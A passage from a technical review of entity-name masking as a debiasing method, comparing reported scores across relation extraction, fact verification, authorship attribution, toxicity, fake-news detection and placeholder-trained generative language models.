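Other results make test-time masking a plausible explanation. LUKE with the same kind of mask scored 63.6 on TACRED in a 2025 study by Mensah and colleagues. Without names or types, RoBERTa scored 22.0 and LUKE 21.3, which is suspiciously low compared with the 57.0 scored by the BERT that Peng and colleagues had trained without either. Such low scores would be unsurprising from models that had never seen a placeholder in training. RoBERTa's 60.9 is more reliable because it equals the score that Zhou and Chen reported for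 a model they had fine-tuned on placeholders.

Adding types to visible names reduced LUKE's drop on ENTRED from 27.7 points to 11.1. But RoBERTa still dropped 25.3 points when given both names and types, so adding types does not reliably prevent the drop.

CoRE, which subtracts the prediction based on the names alone, did better than placeholders on both tests. Its lead on ENTRED may be exaggerated, because it is unclear whether the researchers repeated the search for misleading names against the corrected model. He and colleagues found much smaller gains from CoRE on DREB, whose names come from a different procedure, with LUKE rising from 44.4 to 47.9 and RoBERTa from 50.9 to 55.0. ENTRE's search could partly explain the difference, because it favours names that suggest a wrong relation, and CoRE subtracts such suggestions.

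### Masking under ordinary replacement

Mensah and colleagues tested masking on three datasets: TACRED, REFinD (financial text) and BioRED (biomedical text). For the out-of-distribution tests, they replaced the entities with others of the same type so that none overlapped with the training set. These are the average F1 scores from three training runs:

| Method | LUKE, TACRED | LUKE, REFinD | LUKE, BioRED | RoBERTa, TACRED | RoBERTa, REFinD | RoBERTa, BioRED |
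|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names visible | 63.8 | 73.4 | 51.8 | 61.5 | 72.7 | 47.9 |
| Masking | 61.7 | 71.4 | 40.2 | 60.6 | 71.2 | 45.7 |
| Substitution | 60.3 | 72.9 | 46.7 | 61.2 | 71.9 | 46.8 |
| Structured causal model | 64.8 | 73.8 | 53.4 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 52.5 |
| Variational compression | 66.5 | 74.8 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 74.4 | 52.5 |

Masking lowered all six out-of-distribution scores, by 0.9 to 11.6 points, and all six scores on the original tests, by 2.5 to 8.8 points. Plain substitution also scored lower than the unmasked model in all six out-of-distribution comparisons, although four of the differences were at most 1.1 points.

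Some of these gaps are within the noise. On TACRED, masking lowered RoBERTa's score by 0.9 points, and the standard deviations over the three runs were 0.9 without the mask and 0.8 with it. On BioRED, masking lowered RoBERTa's score by 2.2 points, and the standard deviations were 2.3 and 1.1. The agreement across datasets is more convincing than any single gap. Masking also could not help much on REFinD, because the new names lowered the unmasked models' scores by only 1.6 and 2.4 points.

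The largest loss is suspicious because masked LUKE's score on BioRED fell from 53.2 on the original test to 40.2 after the entity names were replaced. If placeholders had hidden the new names as well as the old ones, the model's input and score would hardly have changed. The mask may have missed some mentions, or the researchers may have applied it only in training. They don't explain the drop, so it is weak evidence about what a properly masked model would do. On TACRED and REFinD, the masked models' scores changed by less than two points, as one would expect.

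Variational compression, which adds noise to the entity embeddings, beat the unmasked model in all six out-of-distribution comparisons. It lowered scores on the original tests by at most 0.7 points, and on BioRED it raised them by 4.3 and 5.3 points. The older structured causal model also beat the unmasked model in all six comparisons. With RoBERTa, it did slightly better than variational compression on TACRED and equally well on BioRED. Both methods only partly obscure a name, and Mensah and colleagues conclude that a model needs some information about the original entity.

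They also take the amount of noise as a sign of how much the model uses context, but their results cast doubt on this. As they narrowed REFinD's test set to the examples with the highest variance, F1 fell only from 75.7 to 71.9 with the original names, but from 74.0 to 54.6 with new names. If the model had relied on context in those examples, new names should have made little difference.

The altered test also replaces alternate names, which can make their labels wrong, and the effect is visible in the scores for individual relations. With variational compression, LUKE recognised 91.5% of the alternate names of organisations in TACRED's original test but only 78.9% after the replacement, a loss of 27 examples, or about 0.8 points of recall over the whole test. For "city of birth", the same model got two of the five examples right with either set of names and the structured causal model got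 one, but five examples are too few to choose between them.

### Why the studies disagree

All four of these comparisons use RoBERTa-large on some version of TACRED:

| Names in the test | Source | Names visible | Placeholders | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, mostly familiar | Zhou and Chen | 74.6 | 60.9 | −13.7 |
| Original, unfamiliar only | Zhou and Chen | 78.7 | 69.4 | −9.3 |
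| Replaced from Wikipedia | Mensah and colleagues | 61.5 | 60.6 | −0.9 |
| Replaced after a search for errors | Wang and colleagues | 49.3 | 61.3 | +12.0 |

Excluding the filtered test, which has a different mix of relations, the masked model scores between 60.6 and 61.3. Masking goes from lowering the score to raising it because the unmasked model does worse as the names become more misleading. The studies' findings on the effect of masking are therefore consistent.

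For the results in the third row, Mensah and colleagues gave the unmasked model names without types, which favors masking. They also say they followed ENTRE's approach, but they don't report how many rounds of replacement they used. Unmasked LUKE lost only 7.3 points in their test, against 27.7 on ENTRED, so they probably didn't search long for names that caused errors.

The scores also give a rough answer to how often names would have to be misleading before masking pays. Suppose that a share *q* of a system's inputs have names like those in ENTRED, and the rest are like TACRED. Masking RoBERTa costs 13.7 points on the ordinary inputs and gains 12.0 on the others, so it breaks even when

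13.7(1 − *q*) = 12.0*q*,

which gives

*q* = 13.7 / (13.7 + 12.0) = 0.53.

By this estimate, masked RoBERTa is the better choice only if more than about 53% of the inputs have adversarial names. The figure is approximate because the F1 of a mixture depends on pooled counts of correct and incorrect predictions rather than the average of the two F1 scores, and because the two test sets contain slightly different examples. Ordinary news text is very unlikely to reach that share, since its names aren't chosen to confuse a model. If every input had names replaced as in the 2025 study, masking would still not have been the better choice.

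Masking breaks even at a much lower share of adversarial inputs when the encoder doesn't have RoBERTa's trouble with new tokens. BERT-large with placeholders scored 70.6 on the ordinary test. The placeholders hide the names, so it should score about the same on ENTRED, although nobody has published that test. Compared with unmasked RoBERTa, it would lose 4.0 points on ordinary inputs and gain 21.3 on adversarial ones, so it would break even when about 16% of inputs are adversarial (4.0 / (4.0 + 21.3)). The choice of encoder and placeholder token may therefore matter as much as the decision to mask.

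### Substitution with a consistency loss

Training on changed names gave some of the largest gains on altered tests. He and colleagues tested MixDebias, their combination of same-type substitution, a consistency loss and reweighting, on all three versions of TACRED. Each cell gives F1 before and after debiasing:

| Model and dataset | Original test | DREB |
|---|---|---|
| LUKE, TACRED | 70.8 → 69.9 | 44.4 → 62.4 |
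| LUKE, TACREV | 80.2 → 80.9 | 50.6 → 72.9 |
| LUKE, Re-TACRED | 88.9 → 88.0 | 39.4 → 77.7 |
| RoBERTa, TACRED | 71.3 → 72.0 | 50.9 → 70.0 |
| RoBERTa, TACREV | 79.4 → 81.0 | 57.2 → 79.2 |
| RoBERTa, Re-TACRED | 87.4 → 87.3 | 46.3 → 82.2 |

On TACRED, LUKE gained 18.0 points with the altered names and lost 0.9 on the original test. For this result, the combined measure BME is

BME = 0.5 × (69.9 / 70.8) + 0.5 × (62.4 / 44.4) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1.41 = 1.20.

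The first ratio is slightly below 1 and the second is far above 1, so the whole improvement comes from DREB. For LUKE on Re-TACRED, BME reaches 1.48, mainly because the baseline of 39.4 was low.

The two older debiasing methods that target biased examples had a much worse trade-off, lowering LUKE's original score by more than they raised its DREB score. Debiased focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that a model can solve from the names alone, raised the DREB score by 4.1 points but lowered the original score by 5.8. Product of experts, which multiplies the model's probabilities by those of a names-only model during training, raised the DREB score by 3.2 points but lowered the original score by 7.5.

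Nearly all the gain from MixDebias came from the altered copies and the consistency penalty. Without them, LUKE's score on the TACRED version of DREB fell from 62.4 to 45.8, and RoBERTa's fell from 70.0 to 52.6. Removing the reweighting changed each score by less than half a point.

Changing the names matters more than enforcing consistency. He and colleagues also tested R-Drop, which processes the same sentence twice with different parts of the network randomly switched off and penalises differences between the two predictions. R-Drop uses a similar penalty but never changes a name, and it raised LUKE's DREB score by only 2.3 points.

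No one has published a masked model's score on DREB, because He and colleagues chose models that keep the names. But DREB keeps the sentences and types of the original test, so masked BERT-large should score about 70.6 on both. That is close to the 70.0 that RoBERTa with MixDebias scored on DREB. On the original test, the debiased RoBERTa scored 72.0, 1.4 points higher than masked BERT-large, and it can still use names when a relation depends on them. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different studies. For example, He and colleagues got 71.3 from the unmasked RoBERTa model that had scored 74.6 for its developers.

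### Renaming whole training documents

Meng and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2024 on longer texts. They renamed the entities in each training document and trained on the original and the renamed copy together. Their loss function penalises wrong labels on the copy, as well as differences between the two versions in the vectors for corresponding entity pairs and in the predictions. They used different names in training and in the altered test to avoid creating a new shortcut.

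With robust training, all six models improved by 11.4 to 12.3 points on the renamed version of Re-DocRED and lost 0.8 to 1.8 points on the original. The best model went from 57.0 to 68.9 on the renamed documents and from 79.3 to 77.5 on the originals, so it still scored 8.6 points lower with new names. The training roughly doubles the number of documents the model has to process.

In the ablation, one BERT-based model scored 51.2 on the renamed documents without any of the additions. These are its scores with different parts of the method:

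| Addition to ordinary training | F1 on renamed Re-DocRED |
|---|---|
| None | 51.2 |
| Correct labels on the renamed copy | 62.1 |
| Consistent vectors | 61.1 |
| Consistent predictions | 61.8 |
| All three | 62.8 |

Training on the renamed copies with their labels provided 10.9 of the 11.6 points. This method, plain substitution, lowered scores in all six of the comparisons by Mensah and colleagues. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Meng and colleagues kept every original document alongside its copy and matched the specific types of the entities. Mensah and colleagues do not say in their 2025 paper whether their altered sentences replaced the originals.

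Some of the improvement may come from practice with obscure names, because the same renaming procedure produced both the training copies and the test. The names differed, but both sets came from Wikidata and probably contained many obscure entities. This objection applies less to MixDebias, which took its training names from TACRED, whereas DREB's names came from Wikidata. The gain would be more convincing if it also appeared on real documents from another source.

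Some evidence suggests that renaming improved the use of context. Meng and colleagues ranked the words in each document by their influence on the model's predictions, then used an existing measure to check whether the most influential words were the ones important to the relation. The model trained on renamed copies scored higher on this measure throughout.

The same idea gave small gains in prompts for GPT-4 Turbo. Meng and colleagues added a copy of each of the prompt's three worked examples, with the entities renamed, and told the model not to rely on the entities alone. The model's F1 rose from 23.1 to 25.1 on the renamed documents and from 32.4 to 34.3 on the originals.

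### Masking only in pre-training

Pre-training with randomly masked names helped most when labelled data were scarce. Peng and colleagues compared ordinary BERT with two versions that had extra pre-training on pairs of sentences, both with 70% of the names blanked. MTB paired sentences about the same two entities, and their own model, CP, paired sentences whose entities share a relation in Wikidata. After pre-training, they fine-tuned each model on different amounts of labelled data with the names visible:

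| Dataset and share of training data | BERT | MTB | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED (F1), 1% | 21.1 | 30.4 | 48.5 |
| TACRED (F1), 10% | 57.9 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| TACRED (F1), 100% | 68.3 | 69.1 | 69.5 |
| Wiki80 (accuracy), 1% | 55.9 | 58.5 | 82.7 |
| Wiki80 (accuracy), 10% | 82.9 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| Wiki80 (accuracy), 100% | 91.3 | 91.6 | 92.2 |

CP outperformed BERT on TACRED by 27.4 points with about 680 training examples, but by only 1.2 points with the full training set. Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to better use of context.

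The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from masking. Both pre-trained models used the same masking rate, so the 18.1-point difference between them on the smallest TACRED set must come from something else. The likely source is Wikidata, which was used in pre-training CP to identify sentences that probably express the same relation. The researchers would have had to pre-train CP with all names visible to isolate the effect of masking, and they report no such version.

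FewRel 2.0 tests how models handle a change of domain by training them on Wikipedia sentences and testing them on biomedical ones. In each test, the model receives examples of several new relations and has to assign further sentences to them. With five relations and one example of each, CP did best at 79.7% accuracy, ahead of MTB at 74.7% and BERT at 74.6%. With five examples of each, MTB did best at 87.9%, ahead of CP at 84.9% and BERT at 82.7%.

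A study from 2023 compared different masks directly and found that hiding names was not the best choice. Mtumbuka and Schockaert pre-trained RoBERTa-large on the labelled training sentences, with one loss for recognising sentences that express the same relation and another for predicting hidden words. They then fine-tuned it and measured F1 on TACREV:

| What they hid in pre-training | F1 |
|---|---|
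| Nothing | 58.7 |
| 15% of entity names | 73.8 |
| The main word of 15% of entity names | 79.4 |
| 15% of all words | 84.6 |

Hiding random words beat hiding names by 10.8 points, but the masks also differ in how many words they hide. Names make up only part of a sentence, so hiding 15% of them gives the model far fewer words to predict than hiding 15% of all words. With no mask, the model has no hidden words to predict. The ranking may therefore reflect the amount of word prediction as well as which words were hidden.

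The baseline was also unusually weak. Zhou and Chen had scored 81.2 on TACREV using RoBERTa-large with visible names and no extra pre-training. Hiding random words scored 3.4 points above that, and hiding names scored 7.4 points below it.

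## Results in fact verification and other text classification

Most tests of masking in relation extraction change only the names in a sentence. In fact verification, researchers have trained a model on one source of text and tested it on another, so the topics, wording and mix of labels change too. Some masks helped in these tests, but the best mask depended on the direction of transfer, and BERT performed much worse with masking alone.

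### Judging a claim against evidence

A fact verification model has to decide whether the evidence it is given supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. The names in the claim should not determine the answer. But in early experiments reported in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019) found that 31 of the 34 statements containing the phrase "American Author" had the same label.

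The experiments used FEVER and the Fake News Challenge (FNC). FEVER has 145,449 training examples, which pair claims with sentences from Wikipedia. FNC has 49,972, which pair headlines with the text of news articles. The FNC task is to label the article's relation to the headline as "agree", "disagree", "discuss" or "unrelated", not to detect fake news as its name suggests.

Suntwal and colleagues had to make the labels of FEVER and FNC match so that they could train on one dataset and test on the other. They treated "supports" as "agree" and "refutes" as "disagree". For tests on FEVER, they merged "discuss" and "unrelated" into "not enough info". For tests on FNC, they split "not enough info" according to where FEVER's builders had found the evidence. A sentence from a page close to the claim became "discuss", and a random sentence from Wikipedia became "unrelated".

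They compared four ways of withholding information. This is one pair from their paper, without the part of the evidence about the aircraft's first flight:

| Treatment | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service. | The A380 … entered commercial service on 25 October 2007 with Singapore Airlines. |
| Deletion | With, the entered commercial service. | The A380 … entered commercial service on with. |
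| Basic tags | With ORGANIZATION, the MISC entered commercial service. | The A380 … entered commercial service on DATE with ORGANIZATION. |
| Overlap tags | With ORGANIZATION-C1, the MISC-C1 entered commercial service. | The A380 … entered commercial service on DATE-E2 with ORGANIZATION-C1. |
| Overlap tags and word categories | With ORGANIZATION-C1, the ARTIFACT-C1 MOTION-C1 commercial ACT-C1. | The A380 … MOTION-C1 commercial ACT-C1 on DATE-E4 DATE-E5 DATE-E6 with ORGANIZATION-C1. |

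In the overlap tags, C marks an entity that appears in the claim and E marks one that appears only in the evidence. The last scheme also replaces many ordinary words with broad categories from the WordNet dictionary, so "entered" becomes MOTION. The tagging software makes mistakes. Here it recognised "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so the tags don't show that both texts are about the same aircraft.

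The model was Decomposable Attention, a 2016 design that compares the words of two texts and has no language model behind it, only pre-trained word vectors. These are its accuracies in per cent:

| Treatment | Train FEVER, test FEVER | Train FEVER, test FNC | Train FNC, test FNC | Train FNC, test FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 48.9 | 69.0 | 41.2 |
| Deletion | 75.3 | 40.2 | 66.5 | 33.3 |
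| Basic tags | 76.2 | 46.3 | 69.4 | 35.7 |
| Overlap tags | 82.3 | 53.6 | 65.9 | 46.5 |
| Overlap tags and word categories | 75.3 | 46.7 | 45.5 | 51.8 |

Masking with overlap tags and word categories produced the largest gain in transfer, 10.6 points from FNC to FEVER. The same masking lowered accuracy by 2.2 points from FEVER to FNC, and by 23.5 points when the model was trained and tested on FNC. Suntwal and colleagues write that all their masks improved transfer, but basic tags lowered accuracy in both directions, by 2.6 and 5.4 points. Only overlap tags without word categories improved transfer in both directions, by 4.7 and 5.3 points, and they lowered accuracy by 1.1 and 3.1 points on the dataset the model had trained on.

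### Why marking the overlap matters

Suppose the claim is that the A380 entered service with Singapore Airlines, but the evidence names Qantas. With basic tags, both airlines become ORGANIZATION, and the evidence seems to confirm the claim. With overlap tags, Qantas becomes ORGANIZATION-E1, which marks it as a different company. The model can then tell whether the claim and the evidence mention the same airline without having the names, which it doesn't need. Compared with basic tags, overlap tags added 7.3 points in transfer from FEVER to FNC and 10.8 in the other direction.

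The tags may also have helped because Suntwal and colleagues started each new tag with the pre-trained vector of an ordinary word such as "person", plus a little random noise. A tag like PERSON-C1 therefore carried some meaning before training began, unlike the placeholders in the RoBERTa relation extraction models, which started with random vectors. But this can't explain the whole advantage over basic tags, which are ordinary category words themselves.

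Overlap can also be a shortcut. Evidence that the A380 never entered service with Singapore Airlines would have the same tags as evidence that it did. About 73% of FNC's examples are "unrelated", and a model could probably identify many of them just from the lack of shared names. Suntwal and colleagues give no scores for individual labels, so it isn't clear whether the tags helped the model tell support from refutation.

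The absolute scores are low. In the FEVER test set, "not enough info" is the correct label for 6,666 of the 19,998 examples, so a program that always gave this answer would score 33.3, exactly the score of the model trained on FNC with names deleted. On FNC, a program that always answered "unrelated" would be right about 73% of the time, far more often than any of the transferred models. (The paper calls the FNC results accuracies in one place and gives the 4.7-point gain as "FNC score", the challenge's own measure, in another, so this comparison may not be exact.)

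### Training a masked and an unmasked model together

In 2021 three members of the group moved to BERT. Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu (2021), *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification*, addresses the concern that masking can discard too much information. For example, replacing "China" with COUNTRY hides that the text is about Asia. To address this, they train two models side by side. A "teacher" reads the original text, and a "student" reads the same text with overlap tags and finer types, such as WRITTEN_WORK.

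Each model has the usual loss for predicting the correct label, and a consistency loss penalises differences between their predictions. If *t*_k and *s*_k are the scores that the teacher and the student give to label *k*, and there are *K* labels, this loss is the mean squared error

*L*_consistency = (1/*K*) Σ (*s*_k − *t*_k)².

For example, if the teacher gives the three labels 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0) / 3 = 0.06. The student can therefore learn from the teacher how likely each label is, including things that the mask has hidden from it. After training, only the student is used. These are the accuracies, averaged over three training runs:

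| Model | Train FEVER, test FEVER | Train FEVER, test FNC | Train FNC, test FNC | Train FNC, test FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original text | 94.2 | 68.9 | 96.4 | 73.2 |
| BERT, masked text | 92.0 | 54.3 | 96.2 | 63.0 |
| Masked student with unmasked teacher | 89.4 | 73.1 | 98.9 | 74.6 |

Masking alone lowered BERT's transfer accuracy by 14.7 and 10.2 points, although the mask included the overlap tags that had helped the older model. A masked student trained with a teacher did better than unmasked BERT by 4.2 and 1.4 points. The paper's table also lists BERT results for the two overlap-aware masks from 2019, but all eight numbers are identical to those for Decomposable Attention, so they can't be evidence about BERT.

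Mithun and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may come simply from averaging two models' behaviour. Testing this would require pairing two unmasked models, and they report no such pair. They also found that the unmasked model gave 15.6% of its attention to names, while the student gave 7.4% to the tags that replace them. This is weak evidence that the student relies less on names, because tags and names are different inputs, and attention to a word doesn't show how much that word affects the answer.

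In a follow-up, *Students Who Study Together Learn Better*, the same three researchers, Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu (2021), train four models that learn from one another. One model receives the original text, and the others receive versions with different masks. The researchers keep the best of the four at the end of training.

| Model | FEVER to FNC, alone | FEVER to FNC, group | FNC to FEVER, alone | FNC to FEVER, group |
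|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini BERT | 69.5 | 73.1 | 54.1 | 74.5 |
| BERT-base, cased | 66.7 | 75.4 | 73.8 | 75.5 |
| BERT-base, uncased | 64.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 77.7 |

Here "alone" means an unmasked model trained without the group. Group training raised all six scores, but the gains of 1.7 and 1.1 points for the two larger models on FEVER were not statistically significant. For transfer from FEVER to FNC, the procedure chose the model given the original text, so the best results in that direction came from an unmasked model that had trained alongside masked ones. From FNC to FEVER, it usually chose a model with the 2019 overlap tags. Mithun and colleagues suggest that models overfit to names more easily on FNC because it is smaller, and that its longer articles leave enough usable text after masking.

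A program that always answered "unrelated" would score 73% on FNC. Unmasked BERT scored below that in every version, and the student and the groups scored between 73.1 and 75.4, so part of the improvement could come from predicting "unrelated" more often. The baseline also varied between the two papers. Cased BERT-base without masking scored 68.9 on this transfer in one and 66.7 in the other, both averages of three runs.

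No one seems to have repeated these experiments with a language model from 2025 or 2026.

### Hiding the topic to identify the author

Authorship attribution means deciding which of several people wrote a text, and authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Models can use topic as a shortcut in both tasks. If one user of a film site reviews only action films, a model can learn to recognise that user by words like "explosion" and then fail to recognise them in a post about cooking. This example comes from Wang's survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), which now covers work up to September 2026.

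The masks for this task hide far more than names. Stamatatos's text distortion keeps the most frequent words and the punctuation and replaces the rarer words with a symbol. The idea is that people use words like "the" and "and" whatever the subject, while the rarer words mostly reflect the topic. *POSNoise* (2020) describes a mask that keeps a fixed list of function words and phrases and replaces topic words with their part of speech. An invented sentence shows the difference:

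| Mask | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | At Wembley, the striker missed a penalty, and the crowd booed him. |
| Proper nouns only | At NAME, the striker missed a penalty, and the crowd booed him. |
| Text distortion | At \*, the \* \* a \*, and the \* \* him. |
| POSNoise | At NOUN, the NOUN VERB a NOUN, and the NOUN VERB him. |

Stamatatos tested text distortion on newspaper articles by Guardian columnists. Wang reports that accuracy rose from 66.2% to 75.1% on articles about new topics and from 39.4% to 58.9% on a new genre. Masking lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on a news collection in which the topic stayed the same.

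Hiding only proper nouns can work as well as hiding most of the vocabulary. In 2018, Sundararajan and Woodard masked proper nouns for a model that identifies authors by predicting text character by character. According to Wang's summary, this raised accuracy on Guardian articles from 70.4% to 80.3% on new topics and from 69.8% to 82.6% on new genres. Masking common nouns instead left accuracy on new topics almost unchanged, at 69.1%. On film reviews, where training and test texts are alike, masking common nouns lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 50.5%. An author's choice of common nouns seems to be useful evidence of who wrote a text, while the names in a column mostly show its topic.

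Researchers can also reduce the influence of topic without hiding words. In one experiment that Wang describes, replacing names and digits and separating punctuation raised accuracy on new topics from 58.4% to 64.3%. Discarding rare character sequences then raised it to 73.2%. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) tested a classifier that left topic words visible and combined ordinary word and character sequences with measures of style and grammar. It reached 83.3% on new topics, compared with 80.9% for character-level masking, a difference that was only just significant (*P* = 0.04).

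A test labelled "cross-topic" may still share topics with the training data. Wang cites a study of a standard authorship verification benchmark in which a model that used only content words scored 0.96, where guessing would score 0.5. Some training and test topics were nearly identical. It is unclear from the score whether the model recognised topics or authors' favourite words, but high accuracy on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model has learned style.

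#### Neural encoders

For neural models that convert a whole text into a vector, heavy masking has usually lowered performance. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) is the most recent direct comparison. The test is to search a collection for texts by the same author, and the score is recall among the first eight results, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| What the mask hides in training | Recall |
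|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.6 |
| Words outside a list of function words | 10.3 |
| Content words, identified by part of speech | 19.1 |
| Words chosen by a probabilistic content mask | 24.7 |

The probabilistic mask doesn't need word lists or taggers for each language, and it was the only mask to outperform unmasked text. A 2024 study of English text also found that part-of-speech masking hurt performance. In searches across genres, where masking is supposed to help, the share with a correct match in the first eight results fell from 22.5% to 19.9%.

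But an encoder can benefit from a lighter mask. Brad, Manolache and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups*, found that BERT-like verifiers relied heavily on names. Training the models without names improved their results, including on DarkReddit, a new dataset from a different source. Wang's survey notes that masking typically helps older, simpler models and hurts learned encoders. However, most of the encoders that lost accuracy had all content words masked, so the extent of the mask may matter more than the type of model. Wang concludes that nobody has tested each mask with each kind of model, which would separate the two effects.

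Researchers often mask text only for older, non-neural models. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) used POSNoise with every non-neural verifier but gave the neural ones the original text, to preserve what their pre-trained vectors encode about word meaning. The clearest recent success is also with a non-neural model. Wang reports that POSNoise improved a grammar-based verifier from 2026 on all 12 collections tested, by 0.005 to 0.080 on a scale of 0 to 1.

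### Identity terms in toxic comments

According to *SS-BERT* (2021), earlier researchers found that identity terms, such as the names of religious and ethnic groups, appear much more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. A classifier trained on these comments may flag "My Muslim neighbours invited us to dinner" because of the word "Muslim". Another team found that BERT gave too much attention to identity terms and too little to the words around them.

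The two remedies that *SS-BERT* describes leave identity terms visible. One adds harmless comments containing these terms to the training data until the terms no longer predict toxicity. The other penalizes the model during training when an identity term influences its prediction too much, and estimates that influence by hiding the term and seeing how the prediction changes. Neither shows what happens when the terms are masked throughout training, though Khani and Liang tested removal on toxic comments and found that it can reduce accuracy.

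The usual typed placeholder is a poor fit for this problem. If "Muslim", "Jewish" and "gay" all become GROUP, the model can't learn a separate association for each word, but it can still learn that comments containing GROUP tend to be toxic. It would then flag harmless comments about groups that rarely appeared in the training data. Deleting the terms avoids this but removes the target of an attack. "Muslims are vermin" becomes "are vermin", which may not be about people at all. Balancing the data seems safer because it keeps the words that identify whom a comment is about.

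### Names in fake news

A name can be a strong clue to whether a news item is fake in one period but not in a later one. In the data for *Generalizing to the Future* (2022), 97% of the items from 2010 to 2017 that mention Donald Trump are real, but only 33% of those from 2018 are. A model that labelled every such item "real" would therefore do well on an in-distribution test from the earlier period but mislabel two thirds of the 2018 items.

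The paper's method, ENDEF, leaves names in the text. During training, one part of the system predicts from the entities alone, another predicts from the content, and their predictions are combined. Only the content part is used after training. This resembles CoRE, which subtracts a names-only prediction in relation extraction, but ENDEF separates the two influences from the start of training. The content part still receives the names as input, so it may keep some of the association between names and labels. The paper reports large improvements on later news in English and Chinese and in a live system, but these results don't show how well replacing names with placeholders would work.

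As with fact verification, no replication of the toxicity or fake news work with a 2025 or 2026 model seems to exist.

### Testing an explanation for the mixed results

One explanation for these results is that masking helps when the hidden attribute changes between training and use and carries little evidence for the label. The cases with a direct comparison between masked and unmasked text allow a rough test:

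| What the mask hides | Does it change? | Evidence lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns, authors on new topics | Yes | Little | +9.9 |
| Common nouns, authors on new topics | Yes | Authors' word choice | −1.3 |
| Common nouns, authors of film reviews | Hardly | Authors' word choice | −14.3 |
| Names in fact verification, basic tags | Yes | Whether both texts share a name | −2.6 and −5.4 |
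| Names in fact verification, overlap tags | Yes | Little | +4.7 and +5.3 |
| Names in fact verification, overlap tags and fine types, BERT | Yes | Little | −14.7 and −10.2 |

The first five rows fit. The two rows on common nouns are especially useful because they use the same mask and model. Hiding these nouns removes about as much misleading information as useful evidence when the topic changes, but only useful evidence when it doesn't. Relation extraction also fits, since masking raised RoBERTa's score only when the names had become very misleading.

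The last row does not fit the pattern. The student trained with a teacher saw the same kind of masked text as the masked BERT that failed, but scored 11.6 points higher on FEVER. If the student was also tested on masked text, as its training suggests, that text contained enough evidence for the higher score, and masked BERT had not learned to use it. This would count against the explanation that BERT knows more about the names than the older model did, so hiding them removed more evidence.

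So the explanation also requires that the model can learn to interpret the masked text. Masking put older models at little disadvantage because they learned the task almost from scratch. A pre-trained model has to adapt to input unlike anything in its pre-training, and may learn patterns from one masked dataset that fail on another.

It is also too easy to decide that an attribute carried important evidence after seeing that masking it did harm. More cases won't fix this weakness in the explanation, but starting with a prediction would make the test fairer. For the Trump items, the attribute has clearly changed and the name alone is weak evidence of whether a story is true, so masking the name should raise accuracy on news from 2018.

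## Results in training generative language models

The fact verification experiments introduced placeholders when fine-tuning BERT, but placeholders can also be used from the start of pre-training. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained generative models this way in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. Generative models, such as GPT and Llama, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token. When questions came with supporting evidence, the models trained with placeholders scored higher than models trained on the same text with its names intact, but they could answer almost no questions without evidence.

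In generative language models, the shortcut is relying on what the model learned about a name during training. A model trained on thousands of sentences about Seattle may use that training to answer a question about the city, even when the document in the prompt is more recent and gives a different answer.

### Hiding names throughout pre-training

A tagging program first finds the names in the training text. It recognises 18 categories, and Cohen and colleagues mask the 11 that cover names, including people, organisations, products and nationalities. They keep dates, amounts and other numbers because they expect the text to make less sense without them. They replace each name with its type and an identifier, so "Barack Obama was born in" becomes "Person74 was born in".

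A placeholder stands for the same person throughout a document but can stand for someone else in the next document, as with the markers in the CNN and Daily Mail dataset. That dataset's procedure used a coreference system, but this one does not, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually get different placeholders, and the model has to infer that they refer to the same man.

The tagging program misses an estimated 10 to 13% of the names, based on a manual check of 50 documents. Cohen and colleagues suppose that most of these are rare names that carry little knowledge, but one of their own examples leaves a famous name unmasked: "The actor who played Jack in Titanic was born in GPE861", where GPE is the tag for countries, cities and states. Anyone who remembers the film can still identify the actor. Descriptions such as "the 44th President" can also identify a person without a name, and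 pronouns reveal gender.

The same program masks the fine-tuning data and every test input, so inputs are masked the same way in training and use. A final step puts the real names back into the model's output. The model has also seen the placeholders many times before fine-tuning, unlike the RoBERTa models in relation extraction.

### Scores with and without evidence

Cohen and colleagues used five model designs from the SmolLM and Llama 3.2 families, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each one from scratch twice with the same settings, once on the original text and once on the masked text. The smallest training corpus had 2.5 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, with some news articles. They also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 10 and 20 billion tokens from a broader mixture. These amounts are small compared with the trillions of tokens developers use to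 train current models.

They then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training set. The results below are for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. LAMA, SQuAD and Natural Questions test factual answers, FEVER is the fact verification dataset from the previous section, and HaluBench tests whether an answer is faithful to its source. FEVER scores are F1, and the rest are accuracy.

| Test | Standard, 2.5B tokens | Names masked, 2.5B tokens | Standard, 20B tokens | Names masked, 20B tokens |
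|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, with evidence | 43.2 | 48.5 | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD, with evidence | 55.9 | 59.8 | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions, with evidence | 16.3 | 19.2 | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| FEVER, with evidence | 86.9 | 94.7 | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| HaluBench, with evidence | 64.3 | 74.7 | 70.4 | 80.3 |
| LAMA, no evidence | 34.7 | 3.9 | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD, no evidence | 33.4 | 1.8 | 27.5 | 1.9 |

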